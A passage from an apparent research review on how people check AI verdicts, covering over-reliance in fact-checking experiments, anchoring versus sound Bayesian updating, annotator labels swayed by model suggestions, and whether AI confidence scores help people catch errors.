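A larger follow-up had a worse result. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, this time including questions on which the AI was confident. One group saw Claude Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short rationale. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence so that people would not simply pick the top one.

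People still picked the model's preferred answer, or at least picked the same wrong answers more often. When Sonnet was wrong, the most common answer among three people was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with the three candidates. On a set of questions about detecting lies, when the model's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11% of the people who chose a candidate chose the right one. Overall accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 61.7%, so here too the total hid the drop on questions Sonnet got wrong.

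Accuracy dropped most on a set of factual questions, where it was 26.3 points lower with the three candidates. The assistant had no web search, so it offered guesses from memory to people who might otherwise have looked up the answer. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups and did not establish that the assistance caused the differences. But a drop that large fits the idea that alternatives without checkable sources do little to protect people from a model's mistakes.

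Their result conflicts with *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, in which a two-sided explanation was the only type that made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The participants in that study could not verify the answers, so an argument against the AI's answer may have been their only hint that it was wrong. A fact-checker with web access has other ways to spot errors. For fact-checking, I would give more weight to the two experiments that tested two-sided displays on factual claims, Jain and colleagues' and Si and colleagues'. In both, people did better overall with plain evidence.

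### Paying people to be accurate

If people follow wrong verdicts because checking is tedious, rewarding accuracy should reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that larger rewards did so. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the ten arrangements with new participants and offered them a bonus equal to their hourly pay. To earn it, people had to rate at least six sentences and get at least 80% right.

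| Display | Accuracy without bonus | Accuracy with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Evidence-only | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 67.1% |

None of these changes was significant. The bonus did raise unaided people's accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged, which tend to be hard, from 61.4% to 67.1% (p = .049). People with the full display showed no such improvement. Their coefficient on the AI's mistakes, compared with unaided people who had the same bonus, was −1.108, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 40%. The full display therefore did more harm with the bonus than without it, mainly because the unaided people it was compared with had improved.

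People who could earn the bonus took longer over each sentence with every display, so the money made them try harder. With the full display, they either did not use the extra effort to look for the AI's mistakes or looked without success. This is evidence against the view that over-reliance is mostly laziness. People may instead have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, as some of Si and colleagues' participants reported.

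The bonus was not an ideal incentive, however. Average accuracy was around 70%, so the 80% threshold may have looked out of reach to many people, and a bonus gives no extra reason to be careful to someone who expects to miss it. People also never found out which verdicts were wrong, so unlike Agarwal and colleagues' participants, they could not learn when to distrust the assistant.

The gain from evidence was also smaller with a bonus. Among people offered one, those with evidence scored 3.5 points higher than those without help, compared with a six-point gain in the main experiment, and the 3.5-point gain was not significant (p = .348). The researchers ran the two assisted bonus groups a week after the others, so a change in who was available on Prolific could account for part of the drop.

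### Time per sentence

Every form of assistance made people slower than working alone, even though the unaided group had to do all of its own searching. The assistant seems to have given people more to read and check instead of replacing that search.

People who saw only the search results took longest, perhaps because they had the most material and no guidance on which parts to read. People also took much longer with the evidence-only display than when working alone, and longer than with some of the other displays. Jain and colleagues suspect that they followed the links to the original pages. Adding a confidence score also seemed to slow people down, especially when they could see the reasoning.

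In Si and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, an explanation with a verdict was the quickest form of help to use. Their participants could not search for themselves. Jain and colleagues paid people by the hour and asked them not to rush. An annotator paid a fixed sum per sentence would have more reason to accept the verdict and move on.

People took longer with every display than with no assistant, but only the evidence-only display significantly improved their accuracy. It therefore suits a team that wants accurate labels on difficult sentences. A team that wants speed would have done better on these sentences with no assistant. *PaperTrail* reports that in other experiments, removing the AI's direct answers reduced over-reliance but often took extra time and did not reliably help people rely on the AI when they should.

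### How far the results reach

The researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group. With that many comparisons, one may well have a p-value below .05 by chance. A common and rather strict correction divides the .05 threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about .006. The harm from the two full displays when the AI was wrong is still significant at that threshold (p < .001 for both), but the overall gain from evidence (p = .023) and the harm from the verdict with a score (p = .042) are not.

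The researchers planned to split accuracy by whether the AI was right, which is some evidence against the worry that they went looking for a pattern after the fact. Bridgers described the split in *Scalable Oversight*, a July 2024 talk, when she had no results to present. The talk also listed several of the choices that the experiment later tested, such as whether to include verdicts and whether to set up a debate. It was still an open question which display would work best.

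Sorting the sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict is right has a weakness that matters most for the evidence-only display. When the assistant misreads a sound passage, someone who sees only the passage has no error to resist and can easily get the right answer. The assistant can also base a right verdict on an irrelevant quotation, and then that person sees only the quotation.

The finding that evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong may mean that people are good at seeing through misleading quotations, or that the quotations were often sound. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. If the quotations were mostly sound, an assistant that selected its evidence to fit a wrong conclusion could mislead people even with the verdict hidden. To find out how sound the quotations were, specialists would have to rate them without seeing the verdict. Researchers could then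 compare people's accuracy on good and bad sets of evidence.

The reference labels may also contain mistakes. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of them by hand and found them very accurate, but sentences on which the AI's own runs disagree are probably ambiguous more often than the rest. If the label is wrong and the AI is right, a person who follows the AI counts as over-reliant. This would make full displays look somewhat more harmful than they were, though the labels would have to be wrong very often to produce a gap of 15 points or more.

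All the results come from one assistant, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, checking answers that a chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Both systems are now old. A current model would get many of the 280 sentences right, and its remaining mistakes would probably come with better arguments. Showing its reasoning could therefore cause harm less often but more harm when it did, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger. In a later wave with more practised checkers, the evidence-only display no longer gave a significant gain.

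Finally, the AI had low confidence on all of these sentences. A display might work differently when the AI is wrong with high confidence and its quotations all support the same verdict. Shi and colleagues call evidence-focused help "a promising starting point" and want researchers to test it on such answers. Confidence-based routing may never send these answers to a person, so an experiment would have to include them deliberately.

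## Is agreement with a displayed verdict anchoring or sound use of information?

People who see a verdict often side with it, even when it is wrong. This may be anchoring, which means being pulled towards a value seen first by more than its worth as information justifies. It may also be sound use of information, since a checker who ignored an AI that is usually right would lose accuracy. To tell which it is, we need to know how far the verdict should have moved the checker's judgement.

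### What a dissenting verdict is worth

Suppose a checker has read the sources on a claim and is 70% sure that it is false. The AI's verdict then appears, and it is "true". If the AI is equally reliable on true and false claims, and its information is separate from the checker's, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of "true" after the verdict = odds of "true" before × r ÷ (1 − r)

Here r is the verdict's reliability. The odds before are 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

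Suppose a checker is 70% sure that each of 1,000 claims is false, and 300 of them are in fact true. An AI that is right 75% of the time will label 225 of the 300 true claims "true", along with 175 of the 700 false ones. Its "true" verdicts are then right in 225 of 400 cases, or 56%, so the checker should switch to "true" when the AI says so. The AI that Jain and colleagues tested was right on only 60.5% of the doubtful sentences. At that reliability, about 182 of 458 "true" verdicts would be right, so a claim labelled "true" would still have a 60% chance of being false, and the checker should not switch.

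In general, a checker who disagrees with a verdict should switch only if the verdict's reliability is higher than the checker's own certainty. A checker who is 70% sure should therefore switch only if the verdict is more than 70% reliable. A less reliable verdict can still lower the checker's certainty, for example from 70% to 60%, which may be a good reason to read another source.

Sound switching also produces errors. With the 75% verdict, a checker who switches whenever Bayes' rule recommends it gains 225 right answers and loses 175, so the total rises from 700 to 750. An experimenter who looked only at the AI's mistakes would see the checker abandon 175 right answers, which counts as over-reliance even by Jain and colleagues' strict definition.

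### When the checker and the AI have read the same sources

The calculation assumes that the AI has information the checker doesn't. If both have read the same three quotations, the verdict is partly a second reading of evidence the checker has already weighed.

In the extreme case, the AI has only those quotations and the checker has read them well. Its verdict then adds no information, and the probability of "true" should stay at 30%. In an intermediate case, the AI might have separate information on half of such claims and be right about those 75% of the time. On the other half, its verdict would be no better than a coin toss once the checker's reading is taken into account. Its effective reliability would then be the average of 75% and 50%, or 62.5%.

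| What the AI's verdict adds | r ÷ (1 − r) | Probability of "true" after the verdict | Should the checker switch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate information on every claim | 3 | 56% | Yes |
| Separate information on half the claims | 1.67 | 42% | No |
| Nothing beyond the shared sources | 1 | 30% | No |

Shared sources also matter when the checker and the AI agree, as in the earlier example of the Wikipedia article. A checker who is 70% sure that a claim is true, and sees the verdict "true" from a 75% reliable AI, should become 87.5% sure if the AI's information is separate from the checker's. If the AI has only the same information, the checker should stay at 70%.

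The AI's verdict still has some value if the checker may have misread the quotations, and overlap can even strengthen a dissenting verdict. Suppose the AI is right on 750 of the 1,000 claims, as before, but tends to make the same mistakes as the checker. It gives "true" on only 125 of the 300 true claims and on 75 of the 700 false ones. The two now disagree on 200 claims instead of 400, and the AI is right on 62.5% of those 200. When two readers of the same evidence rarely disagree, a disagreement suggests that one of them made a mistake, and the better reader is more likely to be right.

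The checker needs to know how often the AI is right on claims where the two disagree, which can't be inferred from its average reliability. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) makes the general point that knowing a person and an AI are both well calibrated isn't enough to tell us when to defer to which.

Professionals also make mistakes when combining an AI's predictions with their own judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, but seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. It helped when the AI was highly confident and did harm when the AI was uncertain. In the model that best fits their answers, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated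 its prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray.

The radiology study also shows theoretically that ignoring the overlap between the AI's information and one's own can make the AI's help harmful, while giving the AI too little weight by itself only reduces the benefit. A person can therefore respond too little to an AI on average and still be misled by it in particular cases. In the large fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people also responded too little to the AI's number. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Alex Moehring, who worked on both studies, suggested training AI tools to concentrate on information that people are not already looking at.

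### Do people respond to how reliable the verdict is?

One sign of anchoring would be that people shift their judgments as much toward a poor verdict as toward a good one. An experimenter testing for this has to make sure that people know which verdicts are poor. Otherwise, equal shifts may show only that people lacked the information to do better.

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, measured such movements. They showed 377 people 160 photographs each and asked for the probability that the person pictured was over 21. They then showed an AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and let people revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. Half the participants learned this figure and how often the AI was right for each age group, while the others learned nothing about its accuracy.

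The two groups changed their answers in much the same way, but this need not mean they were indifferent to the AI's reliability. The uninformed group guessed that the AI was right 67% of the time and the informed group afterwards put it at 68%, so the two groups should have responded similarly if they took reliability into account.

The pattern of the changes is harder to defend. People who were almost sure that someone was under 21, and then saw "More likely Over 21", raised their probability from 2.5% to 31.8% on average. Given how often the AI was right for each age group, Bayes' rule would raise it only to about 7%. People who started just below 50% moved about 8 points, but the rule would have moved them about 24. People therefore moved too far when they were sure and too little when they were in doubt. Some of the large movement was probably sensible, because unaided people were right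 only 62% of the time and their near-certainty was often misplaced. Overall, people moved too little, ending at 66% accuracy against the AI's 76%.

The best evidence in fact-checking that people give a displayed verdict too much weight comes from Jain and colleagues, whose participants did worse overall when shown the reasoning and verdict alongside the evidence than when shown the evidence alone. However, the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the content of the reasoning may have persuaded people, which is a different fault from anchoring on a label.

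### Does the order matter?

Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever piece of evidence comes first, so an effect of order alone is good evidence of anchoring. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested order with numbers that carry no information. They asked 289 people for eight estimates, such as the length of the Mississippi, and gave each person some background and a number that was clearly too high or too low. People who got the number before the background gave estimates closer to the number than people who got it after. On a scale where 0 means repeating the number and 1 means being as far from it as the truth is, estimates averaged 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came second. In a second study, order had a stronger effect when people had to remember a six-digit number at the same time.

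Any influence from a useless number is an error, so this is clear evidence that order can matter. It does not show how much order matters with an AI's verdict, which people have some reason to believe. The re-arrest experiment described earlier compared the two orders using an algorithm's recommendation and found no clear difference in accuracy.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, again compared showing people the AI's recommendation first with asking for their own answer first. In a logic puzzle, people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time and a merely adequate or wrong one otherwise. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, those who saw the recommendation first repeated the AI's poor recommendations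 41% of the time, compared with 36% for those who answered first, a difference that was not significant. When the screen also showed timers counting down, the figures were 59% and 44%, a significant difference. Average accuracy was about the same in both orders, with or without timers.

### Does more time weaken the influence?

Psychologists often explain anchoring by saying that people start from the first value and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, so they stop once they reach something plausible. If this is right, people with more time should follow a wrong verdict less often.

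Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, gave this idea an early test with AI predictions. They first turned it into a version of Bayes' rule with an exponent on each term:

odds after = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

All three exponents equal 1 for an ideal reasoner, and anchoring on the AI means β > 1. If β is 2 and the AI's reliability is 60.5%, the checker who was 70% sure of "false" ends up giving "true" a probability of 50% instead of 40%. They are then about to switch when they should clearly keep their original verdict.

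In the experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts such as past failures and weekly study time. They practised on 15 students and saw the right answers. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, which was true of the practice cases but not of the later ones. They then judged 36 more students with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early.

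Eight of these cases were probes, in which Rastogi and colleagues showed people the opposite of the AI's prediction. The probes used students whom the AI had judged correctly with moderate confidence, so the displayed verdicts were wrong but people had a fair chance of getting the cases right themselves. People rejected 48% of the flipped predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the unaltered cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time whatever the time limit.

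Rastogi and colleagues read this as evidence that time reduces anchoring, but an ideal reasoner would show the same pattern. With 10 seconds, a person learns little about the student and should rely heavily on an AI described as 85% accurate. With 25 seconds, the person knows more and has better grounds to disagree. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would have needed a group without AI under the same time limits, to show how sure people ought to have been before they saw the prediction.

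In a second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues gave people 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 when it was high. Overall accuracy was roughly the same as with other ways of dividing the time. People did better on cases where the AI was wrong with low confidence if the researchers explained why low-confidence cases got more time.

Later results on time pressure are mixed. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 people worked in alternating blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the recommendation first followed poor advice 56% of the time under pressure and 51% without it, a difference that was not significant. The second experiment, which kept the two conditions apart, found a larger rise, from 41% to 59%. The timers also reduced people's unaided accuracy on the puzzle from 66% to 51%, while the AI's stayed at about 70%, so relying on the AI more was at least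 partly reasonable.

Swaroop and colleagues also summarise a study by Cao and others in which people made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. Giving people less time for the first judgment did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and giving them less time to revise it usually reduced reliance. Together, the two studies suggest that hurried people tend to keep the first answer they have, which is the AI's if they see its verdict first and their own if they judge before seeing it.

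None of this establishes that anchoring in the strict sense causes most agreement with wrong verdicts in fact-checking. People give a verdict too much weight in some cases and too little in others, and much of the rest comes from not knowing when the AI is right. The distinction may matter little for an individual decision, but it matters a good deal when several people's judgments are supposed to be independent.

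### What happens to labels when annotators see a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied this in a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators produced over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotations from community conversations about COVID-19 vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, choosing which of 20 themes it expressed, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism".

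A control group saw no suggestions. The other groups saw labels from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list with a note that the tags came from AI
- the suggested labels already highlighted in the form

Annotators adopted GPT-4's suggestions in all three forms. In the control group, which saw no suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. With suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels in the control group and on 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this.

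GPT-4's suggestions did not save time either. Annotators took 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, though they also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. With suggestions, annotators were more confident and felt they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on test questions with obvious answers.

The shift would have changed what an analyst concluded about why people in the community made their vaccine decisions. "Basing decisions on data" was among the rarest reasons in the control group's majority labels, with 4 quotations, but it had 19 among annotators who saw the plain list of suggestions.

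Showing annotators a model's suggested labels also made the model look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding the right labels without adding wrong ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when scored against annotators who had seen its suggestions.

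The task was subjective, which limits what the result shows about fact-checking. Before the main experiment, Schroeder and colleagues had 15 annotators label the themes in the same 19 quotations, and agreement was low to moderate. In the main experiment, some annotators may have accepted a suggestion because it pointed out a theme they had missed among the 20 options. The experiment can't show how many of the changes were improvements. An annotator can look up a factual claim, such as one about the vitamin C content of strawberries, so suggestions might sway people less in fact-checking. Jain and colleagues' results show that they would still sway people to some extent.

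Even if every change were an improvement, the second F1 score would be a poor measure of the model because it compares GPT-4 with people who had just read GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's and Llama's labels also matched each other better (0.62) than either matched the unaided annotators' labels, so labels influenced by one model would probably inflate other models' scores too.

### Five raters and one shared verdict

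Dataset builders often collect several labels per item and take the majority, because separate mistakes tend to cancel out. If five raters are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84%

This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about voting. The 14-point gain depends on the raters making different mistakes, and showing them all the same verdict leads them to make the same ones.

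Suppose each rater has a 50% chance of adopting the displayed verdict on any claim and otherwise judges independently. The table gives the results for an AI as accurate as the raters and for a more accurate one.

| | Each rater | Majority of five | All five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict hidden | 70% | 84% | 17% |
| Verdict shown, AI right 70% of the time | 70% | 75% | 35% |
| Verdict shown, AI right 80% of the time | 75% | 83% | 38% |

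In the second row, no rater has become less accurate, but the majority vote's accuracy has fallen by nine points. In the third, every rater is five points more accurate, but the majority vote is still slightly less accurate than it was without the AI. The raters also agree with each other about twice as often. Researchers commonly treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, so they would mistake the worse data for the better.

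A team can be more accurate if it hides the 80%-accurate AI's verdict from the raters and counts it as a separate vote. If the AI's errors are independent of the raters', the best rule is to accept its verdict unless at least four of the five raters reject it. This rule gives the right answer 88% of the time. In practice the gain would be smaller, because people and AI systems often find the same claims hard.

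When labellers adopt an AI's mistaken verdicts, a model trained on their labels learns those mistakes, even though people appear to have approved the labels. If the labels are used as test data, a system that makes the same mistakes gets credit for them. A single checker deciding whether to publish a claim faces neither problem, so the case for hiding the verdict is stronger in labelling than in everyday fact-checking.

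### Hiding the model's labels in dataset work

Several dataset projects in 2026 hid model labels from annotators, in different ways. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can spot factual errors in reviewers' comments on scientific papers. For part of the data, GPT-5.5 classified errors that experts had noted as either factual or a matter of judgment. Two of the researchers also classified the errors in 178 comments, without seeing GPT-5.5's labels or each other's.

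The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two human labelers scored 0.70 with each other, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.76 and 0.77 with them. The team kept GPT-5.5's labels because neither person had seen its answers, which makes the agreement evidence that its labels were about as good as theirs. GPT-5.5 was also one of the systems under test, so the team repeated the comparison using the human labels and found no significant difference between GPT-5.5 and their own system.

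In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) at the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled sentences in eleven languages according to what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. They cite Schroeder and colleagues' findings as a reason for having annotators judge each sentence before anyone considers the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between the annotators and the model, keeping the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The model still had some influence, because the team had used GPT-4o to help find the patterns that went into the annotators' guidelines and model predictions to choose which sentences to relabel.

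A partly blind arrangement can save labour. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin, 2026), one expert and a language model separately decided which claims in online messages were worth fact-checking. If they disagreed, or if the model gave three different answers in three runs, a second expert made the final decision after seeing both labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model. This prevents the second expert from favouring a label because it came from the AI, but they still start from two proposed answers. If the first expert and the model make the same mistake, nobody reviews it.

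Instructions to ignore a model's label are hard to enforce, so the safest method is to leave it out of the annotators' files. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used this method when two people judged whether changes to a language model had corrected its factual answers. The external annotator's form omitted the results of an automatic pre-filter and the name of the experimental condition. The two agreed on 84% of cases before discussing their differences.

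Other teams still have people correct the model's labels. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed a model's labels for the emotions in 40 passages, and agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers then tried a blind round, but went back to showing the labels for another 160 passages. Because the annotators saw the model's labels, their agreement with it can't show how often they would have chosen the same labels on their own.

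## Does a confidence score help people catch the AI's errors?

Designers often add a confidence score to a verdict, hoping that checkers will follow the AI when the score is high and look harder when it is low. This fails if the AI's wrong verdicts don't get lower scores than its right ones, or if checkers don't respond to low scores in a way that makes them more accurate.

### Calibration and discrimination

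An AI that gives every verdict a confidence score of 80% and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But people can't use the scores to tell which verdicts are wrong, because right and wrong verdicts get the same score. The scores lack discrimination, which is the degree to which right verdicts get higher scores than wrong ones.

In an invented example, three AIs judge the same 100 claims and get the same 80 right. A checker has time to recheck 50 claims and picks those with the lowest confidence scores.

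| | Scores | Right verdicts | Calibrated? | Errors among the 50 rechecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 80% on every claim | 80 of 100 | Yes | about 10 of 20 |
| Varying score | 96% on 50 claims, 64% on the other 50 | 48 of 50 and 32 of 50 | Yes | 18 of 20 |
| Inflated score | 99% on the first 50, 90% on the other 50 | 48 of 50 and 32 of 50 | No | 18 of 20 |

The AI with inflated scores is badly overconfident on the second 50 claims, but its scores rank the claims in the same order as the varying scores do, so the checker finds the same errors. A developer can fix the calibration later by testing the AI on claims with known answers and replacing 90% with 64%. This correction would not help the AI with the constant score, because it gives every claim the same score.

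The AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant score and 0.75 for the other two.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence initially differed from its accuracy by about 18 points on average. A standard correction cut the gap to about 8 points, but the corrected scores were still distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. On the questions about detecting deception, the AUROC was about 0.5, so the scores did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

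Even a score with good discrimination may not help if the checker tends to get the same claims wrong as the AI. Suppose a checker accepts the verdicts scored 96% in the example and relies on their own judgment for the 50 scored 64%. If the checker alone would get 36 of those 50 right, the total is 48 + 36 = 84, four more than the AI alone. If the checker would get only 30 right, the total is 78, and the checker would have done better to accept every verdict.

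### People followed the score and were no more accurate

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this problem early. They gave 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and asked them to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases with feedback, each participant judged 40 more. For each one, they made a prediction, saw the AI's information, then chose between their own prediction and the AI's. They earned five cents for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

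Some participants saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues drew equal numbers of cases from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so people saw many more low-confidence predictions than they normally would.

The scores changed people's behaviour as intended. Without them, people switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. When the scores were shown, people switched more often if confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch a little less if it was below 60%. The effect also appeared among people who couldn't see the AI's prediction and had to decide whether to hand it the case.

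Showing the confidence score did not significantly improve people's accuracy. People working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%. The AI was more accurate at every confidence level, though by less when it was unsure. People already agreed with most of its confident answers, so there were few answers for the extra trust to change, and they had no better judgment of their own to rely on when the AI was unsure.

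Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage by training a version of the AI without its most important input, marital status, and telling those participants that they had information it lacked. This made no significant difference to accuracy either, perhaps because the weaker AI was only one point less accurate than the full one. With nine people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

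Fact-checkers can be in a better position to use a confidence score. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, unaided people were more accurate than the AI on sentences with low confidence scores, so checkers could have gained by setting the verdict aside when the score was low. The researchers had also explained that the percentage on the screen was roughly the chance that the AI's rating was right. People who saw the verdict with its score still did worse on the AI's mistakes than people who worked unaided.

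### Scores that are too high or too low

In both of those experiments the scores were fairly well calibrated. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of poorly calibrated scores in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. In their first experiment, 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed, saw an AI's suggestion and score, and made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average score was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

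| Average score (the AI was right 70% of the time) | People who noticed the mismatch | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 of 42 | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | no mismatch | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 11 of 42 | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

Most people in the two miscalibrated groups thought the scores were about right, and they trusted the AI as much as people with the calibrated one did. Those with the overconfident AI followed more bad advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more good advice.

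In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, gave them the right answer after each practice task and reported the AI's overall performance. This time, about three quarters of the people who worked with a miscalibrated AI recognised that it was miscalibrated.

Participants who learned that their AI was overconfident lost trust in its predictions, and their average rating fell from 5.2 in the first experiment to 4.4. Someone who learns that an AI's scores are ten points too high should subtract ten points and trust its verdicts as before, since its accuracy has not changed. Trust in the underconfident AI also fell, from 5.0 to 4.4, although participants had just learned that it was better than its scores suggested. Trust in the calibrated AI did not fall significantly after the same kind of feedback,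 so the loss seems to come from learning about the miscalibration and not merely from seeing the AI make mistakes.

People who knew that the AI was overconfident followed less of its bad advice but also rejected more of its good advice, and the outcome was not significantly better. Warning people that the scores are too high is therefore a poor substitute for correcting the scores before showing them.

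### The checker's own confidence

A displayed score can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people did the same income task in three stages of 40 cases, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. They reported their confidence in each of their own predictions, and in the second stage they did so before seeing the AI's answer to that case. The AI was right on 80% of its cases, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People were right on about 64%.

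During the second stage, people's average confidence moved closer to the AI's, and in the third stage, without the AI, it was still closer than at the start. Some people became more confident and others less. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or decided alone while they watched. The shift was smaller among people who learned after each case whether they had been right.

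The drift was harmful for most participants. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made them more overconfident. At the start, more accurate people had also tended to be slightly more confident, but this relationship was no longer detectable in the second and third stages. No group went through all three stages without an AI, so practice may account for part of the change, although people's accuracy stayed the same throughout.

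A similar effect appears in fact-checking. Sun reports that people in the experiment by Warren and colleagues were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty figure was high, even though that figure was unrelated to whether the AI was right. The difference was small, about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but it matters to a team that uses checkers' stated confidence to choose which claims need a second opinion, because some of that confidence comes from the AI's number.

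Moving towards the AI's confidence can also help people if the AI is less certain than they are. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They practised with the right answers, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and then took a test alone. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were cautious for such an accurate system. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's label.

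Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Their calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, where 0 is perfect, and they gave fewer extreme answers. Accuracy at telling the two kinds of cell apart rose by three or four points in all three groups, so the cautious group did not improve more than the others. People who saw the cautious display seem to have learned to be less certain in general, which is useful for novices who overrate themselves but does not help them find a particular mistake.

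Designers face a conflict when the AI is much better than the checker. If the AI is right 94% of the time, a calibrated confidence score has to be high in most cases, but people who adopt that level of confidence will be too sure of their own unaided judgments.

### Correcting people's confidence in themselves

Whether a checker should switch to an AI verdict that contradicts their own depends partly on how sure they are, and people do take this into account. In a small analysis of 206 disagreements between 27 people and an AI, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. If the checker's confidence is misplaced, even a perfect AI confidence score can lead to bad decisions.

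Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, tried to calibrate people's confidence in their own judgment instead of the AI's confidence. In their first study, 94 people predicted incomes, saw the AI's predictions and then made their final decisions. Showing the AI's confidence made people less likely to follow wrong advice but more likely to reject correct advice, and did not significantly change their accuracy.

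A second study tested three ways of calibrating people's confidence in their own predictions, with 241 participants who worked without AI. Some had to say why their prediction might be wrong, some could bet coins on it, and some practised with feedback that showed whether they had been too confident or not confident enough. Giving reasons against their prediction and practising with feedback improved people's calibration, but betting did not. People found arguing against themselves demanding. Those who got no help were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the two improved groups did.

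Ma and colleagues then used the feedback method with 117 people who saw an AI's predictions and confidence. When they disagreed with the AI, the trained group followed the more confident side more often than an untrained group did. They were more accurate and rejected good advice less often, but they followed wrong advice about as often. They made more errors than the untrained group when the AI was confident and wrong, or unsure and right. Following the more confident side works well on average but fails in those cases.

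The feedback session also gave the trained group extra practice on the task, with the right answers, which probably explains some of the improvement. They were right on 78% of cases before seeing the AI's advice, compared with 75% for the AI, and the advice did not significantly raise their accuracy.

### When the verdict is "unsure"

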